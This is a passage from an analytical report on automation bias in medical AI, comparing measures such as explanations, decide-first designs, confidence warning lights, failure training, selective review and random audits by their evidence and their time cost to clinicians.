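Even where AI is more accurate, its errors may differ from the doctor's. In Agarwal's study, most radiologists were less accurate than the AI, yet the best combination of the two was more accurate than either alone. The accuracy lost in these experiments comes from how people use their knowledge, and training or a different division of work could in principle recover some of it.

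Accuracy also counts every error equally. In the opening example, suppose the 30 errors that the expert corrected were missed cancers and the 50 that the expert introduced were false alarms. The overrides would then be worthwhile if a missed cancer did more than about 1.7 times as much harm as a false alarm, as it surely does. If the expert instead corrected false alarms and introduced missed cancers, the overrides would be even more harmful than the error counts suggest. Gitau (2026), in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, gives an example from bone marrow cancer, where a system could recognise typical cancer cells well but fail on a rare form that is most common in aggressive disease, and its average score would hardly show the failure.

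Someone must also notice when the system gets worse. Suppose a hospital replaces a scanner and the AI's error rate rises from 5% to 15%. Nothing on the screen would alert doctors who no longer form their own opinions. An expert who independently reviewed 200 random cases would probably see a clear warning, with about 30 errors instead of about ten. Auditing a very accurate system would require a much larger sample, and the auditors would have to maintain their own skills, which Gitau thinks pathologists risk losing when they hand routine slides to AI.

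### Four kinds of task

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu, who questioned whether the effect in Qazi's trial was specific to AI, have also proposed a framework that divides tasks into four zones. The zones depend on whether the person or the AI is more accurate and whether their errors are complementary, meaning that each tends to be right where the other is wrong.

How much an expert can add to a more accurate system depends on how often the expert is right when the system is wrong, which their overall accuracy does not show. Suppose a system is right in 950 of 1,000 cases and an expert working alone is right in 900. If the expert is right in 40 of the 50 cases the system gets wrong, always choosing the correct answer when either has it would get 990 right. If the expert is right in only five of those 50, the maximum is 955, hardly better than the system alone. To find out how often the expert is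 right when the system is wrong, a hospital has to have both judge the same cases separately.

The table places a task in each zone, using evidence from studies that did not set out to test the framework.

| | Complementary errors | Mostly shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| **Person more accurate** | Classifying birds: the person decides, with AI advice | Diagnosing atypical cases: AI advice adds little |
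| **AI more accurate** | Reading chest X-rays for the diseases Agarwal tested: divide the cases between them | Routine insulin adjustment: let the AI decide, and audit it |

The evidence for the left-hand column is fairly good. People working with AI classified more birds correctly than people or AI alone, which would be very unlikely if both failed on the same pictures. For chest X-rays, the calculated combination of expert and AI readings outperformed the AI alone. The Swedish mammography trial used the AI's score to choose which images got a second reader, which is one way to divide cases.

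The right-hand column is more speculative. Medical Economics reports that physicians matched or beat AI on cases with atypical features in a few recent studies, but it does not report whether the two made the same mistakes. They may well have, because an unusual illness that resembles a common one can mislead both. With insulin, a doctor and an AI system work from much the same blood sugar readings and dosing rules, so a doctor who reviews each routine change probably has little to add. Part of the AI's advantage may come from adjusting the dose more often than a clinic can, which is a reason to let it act without waiting for approval. The doctor may have more to add when a patient has stopped eating or started another drug, because the doctor may know about the change before it shows in the readings.

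A task can also change zones as a patient's care progresses. In the o1 study that allenlimd criticises, the AI scored 67% when patients arrived in the emergency department, compared with 50% to 55% for two experienced physicians. By the time the hospital admitted the same patients, with full test results available, the AI's lead was no longer statistically significant. An emergency department might therefore be justified in following the AI over its doctors when a patient arrives, but not a few hours later.

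## What reduces over-reliance, and what does it cost the user?

When an expert makes the final decision, a measure against over-reliance should lead them to reject more wrong advice without rejecting much more correct advice. A warning that makes doctors distrust every recommendation would reduce over-reliance but could leave patients worse off if the system is usually right. Each measure also takes some of the user's time, and trials often don't report how much.

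### Explanations

An explanation should help users see when the advice is wrong. In the maze experiments, the explanation was a drawn route, which made a wrong answer easy to spot. But most explanations give reasons to accept the system's answer, and these can persuade users even when the answer is wrong.

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal and colleagues (2021) had online participants judge the tone of reviews and answer law-school admission questions, with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. The AI's answers improved participants' results. Adding explanations did not improve them further, but it made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

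Jabbour and colleagues (2023) found that explanations did little to protect clinicians from biased AI advice. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants diagnosed the causes of respiratory failure from real X-ray cases, and half of them saw explanations with the AI's ratings. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. A deliberately biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points without explanations and by 9.1 points with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

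*Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which misleading explanations made medical students less accurate and correct ones did not significantly help. The 111 students, who had not yet begun their main hospital placements, answered 25 exam-style questions. According to *Study* (Solan, 2026), a news article about the trial, they were right 21% of the time with no explanation, 23% with correct explanations and 9% with misleading ones. Both kinds of explanation raised their confidence by about the same amount.

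In the misleading group, 70% of the wrong answers were the option that the explanation promoted, so these students chose it on about 64% of all questions. Oddly, correct explanations of similar length and format led students to the right answer only 23% of the time, perhaps because they pointed less plainly to an answer. The students' unaided score was also about what they would get by guessing among five options, so they had little knowledge for judging any explanation, whereas experts usually have more.

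*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested 101 American radiologists on 20 cases each. Some worked without AI. The others saw a diagnosis from GPT-4 with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with reasons, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The ranges in the table depend on whether the explanation was also correct.

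| Advice from GPT-4 | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Gain in accuracy over no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 81–90% | 25–31% | 5.0 points (could be chance) |
| Five diagnoses | 75–88% | 63–80% | 2.5 points (could be chance) |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 91–94% | 30% | 12.2 points |

Radiologists followed GPT-4's wrong advice about as often when they saw its step-by-step reasoning as when they saw only its diagnosis, although Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped them identify its errors. The reasoning seems to have helped mainly by making them more willing to accept right advice. GPT-4 was also right in 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step and in 15 when it gave only a diagnosis. Once the researchers adjusted for differences between the radiologists, such as experience, the advantage of the reasoning over the diagnosis alone could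 be due to chance.

The list of five suggestions was meant to widen the radiologists' thinking, but when the first suggestion was wrong, they followed it more often with the list than with any other format. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so readers stop considering other possibilities. The comparison also involves different cases, because GPT-4's first suggestion was wrong in seven cases with the list and four with step-by-step reasoning.

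In another 2026 study, primary care clinicians diagnosed skin disease from images with several kinds of AI help and did best when the AI gave no explanation. Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* reports that wrong explanations did not mislead them, but explanations from a language model improved their accuracy less than any other kind of help. Laypeople, who judged whether a mole was cancerous, were easier to sway. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that a language model's explanations raised their accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong.

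The two studies' results may differ because the radiologists could check more of the explanation. They had a short written history with each image, so they could compare GPT-4's reasoning with stated facts. A doctor can do little to check a sentence about the colour or border of a rash beyond looking at the picture again. This is only a guess. However, written explanations did lead to over-reliance in *Fool Me Once?* (2024), in which 85 doctors and medical students examined chest X-rays with different kinds of explanation.

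Explanations can also have opposite effects on the same person. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues had 200 people classify prices online with AI help. Explanations directly reduced negative consultations, but they also made people trust the AI's competence more and hold it more responsible for the decision. Both of these were associated with more negative consultations.

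Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 studies and concluded that explanations are often not enough to improve accuracy or reduce automation bias. Both very technical and very simple explanations could reinforce misplaced trust, especially among less experienced professionals who knew little about AI. Spending more effort on verification reduced complacency. The review excluded conference papers, so it omits much of the computer science research on explanations, including the study by Bansal and colleagues.

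Explanations take time to read even when they do not help. In the radiology experiment, the step-by-step answers averaged 189 words and the plain ones 63. Reading the extra 126 words would take about half a minute per case, or 20 minutes a day for a radiologist with 40 cases, and checking the reasoning against the scan would take longer.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

Cognitive forcing means designing a system so that people must think about a problem before accepting its answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three versions in an online experiment with 199 people, who chose ingredients to make meals healthier. One required people to answer before they saw the AI's suggestion, another made them wait for it, and a third showed it only if they asked.

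People relied less on wrong suggestions with these designs than when they saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. But they gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. In a workplace, staff who dislike a step may click through it or stop using the system. People who enjoy demanding thinking also benefited more from the designs than those who don't, so the designs may do least for the users who most need them.

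The participants were not experts, and a physician who has already made a diagnosis might defend it too stubbornly. Everett and colleagues found little sign of this in their trial with a customised GPT-4. Of the 43 physicians who answered before seeing the AI's analysis, 14 did not discuss the case with the AI further, but all 14 still changed some of their answers.

The trial did not show that deciding first leads to better answers. Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored slightly higher overall than those who decided first, though the difference could be due to chance. They also scored 8.9 percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, which is harder to explain by chance. But the researchers planted no errors in the AI's analysis, and the AI was usually more accurate than the physicians. The same effect that makes seeing bad advice early harmful might therefore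 have helped physicians in this trial.

Other evidence on when to show AI advice is also mixed. Spitzer and colleagues cite evidence that diagnostic suggestions help more when they arrive before a physician has formed a first hypothesis. But in the study of skin disease, people deferred more to the AI if they saw an explanation before making their own diagnosis. A hospital might therefore show the advice first to benefit from a very accurate system, or ask for the doctor's opinion first if it is worried about rare but serious errors.

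Physicians assigned to answer first in Everett's trial took an average of 688 seconds per case, compared with 631 for those who saw the AI first. That 57-second difference could be due to chance. It rose to 92 seconds when the researchers excluded six participants who were supposed to answer first but had not followed the instructions. Excluding people after a trial can bias the comparison, but 92 seconds may be closer to the extra time physicians need when they follow the procedure.

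Deciding first also limits how much time a system can save. In the earlier worked example, a task takes ten minutes unaided and the advice takes one minute to read. An expert who does the whole task and then reads the advice takes at least 11 minutes, so the system can improve the decision but cannot make it quicker than working alone. A quicker option is to ask for a provisional diagnosis first, as the skin study proposes. If that took two minutes, the system could still save time, but a hasty first opinion is a weaker test of the advice.

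Designers can also withhold the recommendation. *Can Less Be More?* (de Vries, Franke and Schrills) compared a system that recommended one diagnosis and treatment for children's forearm fractures with one that gave feedback on the user's own ideas. The study found no significant difference in how the change affected experts and novices, but with only 21 participants, it could have missed a large one.

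### Warning signals

A warning signal tells the user which recommendations are most likely to be wrong. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested one in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a preprint. Seventy-two physicians, all with training in AI, diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. The researchers had planted serious errors in the advice for three of the cases.

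Half of the physicians saw only the advice. The other half also saw how accurate ChatGPT was on standard medical tests, along with a percentage and a coloured light for each recommendation. In its registration of the trial, Lahore University of Management Sciences explains how the light works:

1. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 each rate their confidence in the recommendation.
2. The software averages the three ratings.
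3. The light is red if the average is below ChatGPT's usual accuracy on the medical tests.
4. It is orange if the average is higher than that but below 100%.
5. It is green only if the average is 100%, and the usual safety warnings stay on the screen even then.

Physicians with the signals scored an average of 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning across all six cases (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the signals helped only on the three cases with planted errors, the gain on those would be about 15 points. In the team's earlier trial, planted errors in GPT-4o's advice lowered scores by 14.0 points over six cases, so the signals might recover about half of that loss. But the two trials used different physicians and models, and the confidence interval is wide.

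The trial cannot show whether the light, the percentage or the general accuracy figure made the difference, because the same physicians saw all three. A general reminder to judge the AI's accuracy may not be enough. *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems* reports that a step meant to align physicians' trust with the AI's accuracy did not improve their diagnoses. Physicians who took this step overestimated the AI's accuracy by about 30% and got no warning that they trusted it too much. The coloured light might do better because it refers to the specific case the physician is judging.

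The planted errors probably made the light look more reliable than it would be in practice. The researchers altered GPT-5.1's advice and then used GPT-5.1 as one of the three models that rated it. A model may easily detect a mistake that someone else inserted but repeat one of its own. The other two models might share that mistake if they were trained on similar text. All three would then be confident in the wrong advice, and the light would reassure the doctor.

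In an invented example, a system makes 50 errors in 1,000 recommendations. Doctors catch 40% of the errors without lights. With lights, they check the red cases closely and catch 80% of the errors there, but they check the other cases less carefully and catch only 10% of the errors in those.

| | Errors marked red | Other errors | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| No lights | none | 50 | 20 |
| The rating models recognise most errors | 40 | 10 | 33 |
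| The rating models share most errors | 10 | 40 | 12 |

In the last row, doctors are less safe with the lights than without them. A hospital should therefore test such a signal on errors the system actually makes, and measure how often it fails to mark them.

A doctor can read a coloured light in a second or two, so nearly all the extra time goes to acting on it. Suppose that, in 1,000 recommendations, the lights mark 40 of the 50 errors red, and also 95 of the 950 correct recommendations. At six minutes per check, checking the red cases would take 13.5 hours, compared with 100 hours to check every recommendation. If half of the correct recommendations were red, the checks would take about 51 hours, and doctors would probably start to ignore the lights, as they ignore needless drug alerts.

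### Practice with a system that fails

People who have seen an aid fail may check it more carefully than people who have only heard that it can. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of automated decision aids*, tested this with 24 people in a process-control simulation where an automated aid diagnosed faults. Participants who saw rare failures of the aid during training later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly than the others, though the training did not eliminate complacency. Participants who followed a wrong diagnosis tended to have checked the least.

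In the later life-support experiment, students who had experienced an early failure were also less likely to follow the final wrong diagnosis. Both experiments were short and took place in a laboratory, so they do not show whether the effect lasts for months.

There is less evidence about professionals. In research on AI-based personnel selection cited by de Vries and colleagues, Kupfer and colleagues found that awareness of possible system errors led both experts and novices to review cases more thoroughly and make better decisions. But encountering errors may not create that awareness. In experiments by Vinas and colleagues, physicians kept following an AI's useless labels, perhaps because nobody pointed out the failures. Training should therefore show clearly that the advice was wrong and how a check could have revealed it.

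Airport security offers a model for keeping up such practice. Software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags, and screeners learn afterwards whether they found them. A hospital could safely plant wrong advice in real patients' records only if it was certain to reveal each error before anyone acted on it. It could use past cases instead, but then doctors would know they were taking a test.

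Such practice would take doctors only two hours a year if they spent 30 minutes every three months on ten past cases, some with wrong advice. They would also spend longer checking advice afterwards, which is the purpose of the training but adds to their workload. If the practice cases contained far more errors than the real system makes, doctors might become too suspicious and reject good advice. Telling them the real error rate at the end of each session could reduce this risk.

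### Selective review

An expert could save more time by checking only the recommendations that are most likely to be wrong or would do most harm. In the earlier worked example, the time for a check (v) is six minutes, the chance that it reveals an error (d) is 0.8, and the time to correct one (w) is ten minutes. The model then gives this rule:

check if p > v ÷ [d × (L − w)]

As before, L is the loss from an uncorrected error, but p is now the chance that this particular recommendation is wrong.

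| Loss from an error, in minutes | Check if the chance of error exceeds | Check if the system's confidence is below |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8.3% | 91.7% |
| 1,000 | 0.76% | 99.24% |
| 10,000 | 0.075% | 99.92% |

The confidence threshold should depend on how serious the decision is. A system that is 95% sure might be good enough to label routine correspondence, but not to approve a dangerous drug. For the most serious decisions, the threshold is so high that a hospital could hardly verify that the system meets it, so sending all of those cases to an expert is simpler.

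The rule works only if the system's confidence is calibrated, meaning that recommendations with a stated confidence of 95% are right 95% of the time. Suppose an error would lose the hospital 1,000 minutes, and the system's stated confidence is 99.5% but it is right only 95% of the time. A user following the rule would skip the check, although checking would take about 6.4 minutes and avoid an average loss of 40 minutes. Each skipped check would lose the hospital more than half an hour on average, even after counting the time saved by not checking.

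Stated confidence helps users choose which cases to review only if it is lower when the advice is wrong. Calibration doesn't guarantee this. A system that is right 95% of the time and states 95% confidence in every case is perfectly calibrated, but gives no help in choosing. For some of the financial documents in *The Checking Problem*, stated confidence was almost useless for deciding what to review.

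Selective review also changes the expert's work. In the example with useful lights, 5% of all recommendations are wrong, but about 30% of the red ones are. A reviewer who often finds errors may stay more alert than one who rarely does. But the remaining cases are harder, so they may be more tiring to review and take longer each. Cutting the number of cases by 80% may therefore cut reviewing time by less than 80%.

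The best evidence for using AI to direct experts' attention comes from the Swedish mammography trial, in which a radiologist still read every image. The result gives much less support to having nobody check the cases that AI classifies as safe.

### Random audits

When experts review only the AI's low-confidence cases, they don't find errors in the high-confidence ones. A random audit also sends them a sample of high-confidence cases. The sample must be random because reviewers who picked cases that look suspicious would miss errors that seem plausible.

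Suppose a department accepts 800 recommendations a week without review and audits 40 of them. At six minutes each, the audit takes four hours. If 0.5% of the recommendations are wrong and a check reveals 80% of errors, the auditor has about a 15% chance of finding one each week. If the error rate rises to 5%, the chance is about 80%. The audit would soon reveal a serious decline in accuracy, but it would catch only about one in 25 errors.

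Showing that a system is very safe takes far more work. If an auditor checks 300 random cases perfectly and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1%. At six minutes per case, that audit would take 30 hours. To rule out a rate above 0.1%, a department would have to check about 3,000 cases and find no errors, which would take 300 hours. Departments could share this work if they used the same version of the system on similar cases.

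Auditors should form their own opinion before they see the system's answer, which could otherwise mislead them as it misled the first user. This slows each audit but gives experts regular practice without the system. The department can use the results to adjust the confidence threshold and to repeat its tests after every update.

### How the measures compare

The costs in this table are partly estimates from the worked examples, because several of the studies did not measure users' time.

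| Measure | Effect | Cost to the user | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations that expose a mistake | Fewer wrong answers accepted when they make a slow check quick | Seconds to read, if the task allows such an explanation | Moderate: good experiments, but with mazes and non-experts |
| Explanations that argue for the answer | Mixed: they can raise overall accuracy but often make wrong advice more convincing | About half a minute for 126 extra words, plus any checking | Moderate: several trials with clinicians, with conflicting results |
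| Deciding before seeing the advice | Less over-reliance among online users, no clear gain in accuracy for physicians | About one to one and a half minutes per case in one trial, and users dislike it | Moderate for non-experts, weak for experts |
| Warning lights | Reasoning scores 7.6 points higher with planted errors | Seconds to read, then a full check of each marked case | Weak to moderate: one randomised trial, not yet tested on natural errors |
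| Practice with failures | More thorough checking and probably fewer commission errors | Perhaps two hours a year, plus longer checks | Moderate in the laboratory, weak for professionals |
| Selective review | Less checking, with few extra errors if confidence separates right advice from wrong | Fewer cases, but harder ones | Strong for choosing second readers in mammography, weak where nobody reads the rest |
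| Random audits | Reveal errors among unreviewed cases but prevent few directly | Four hours a week for 40 cases at six minutes each | Sound statistical basis, but little direct evidence on over-reliance |
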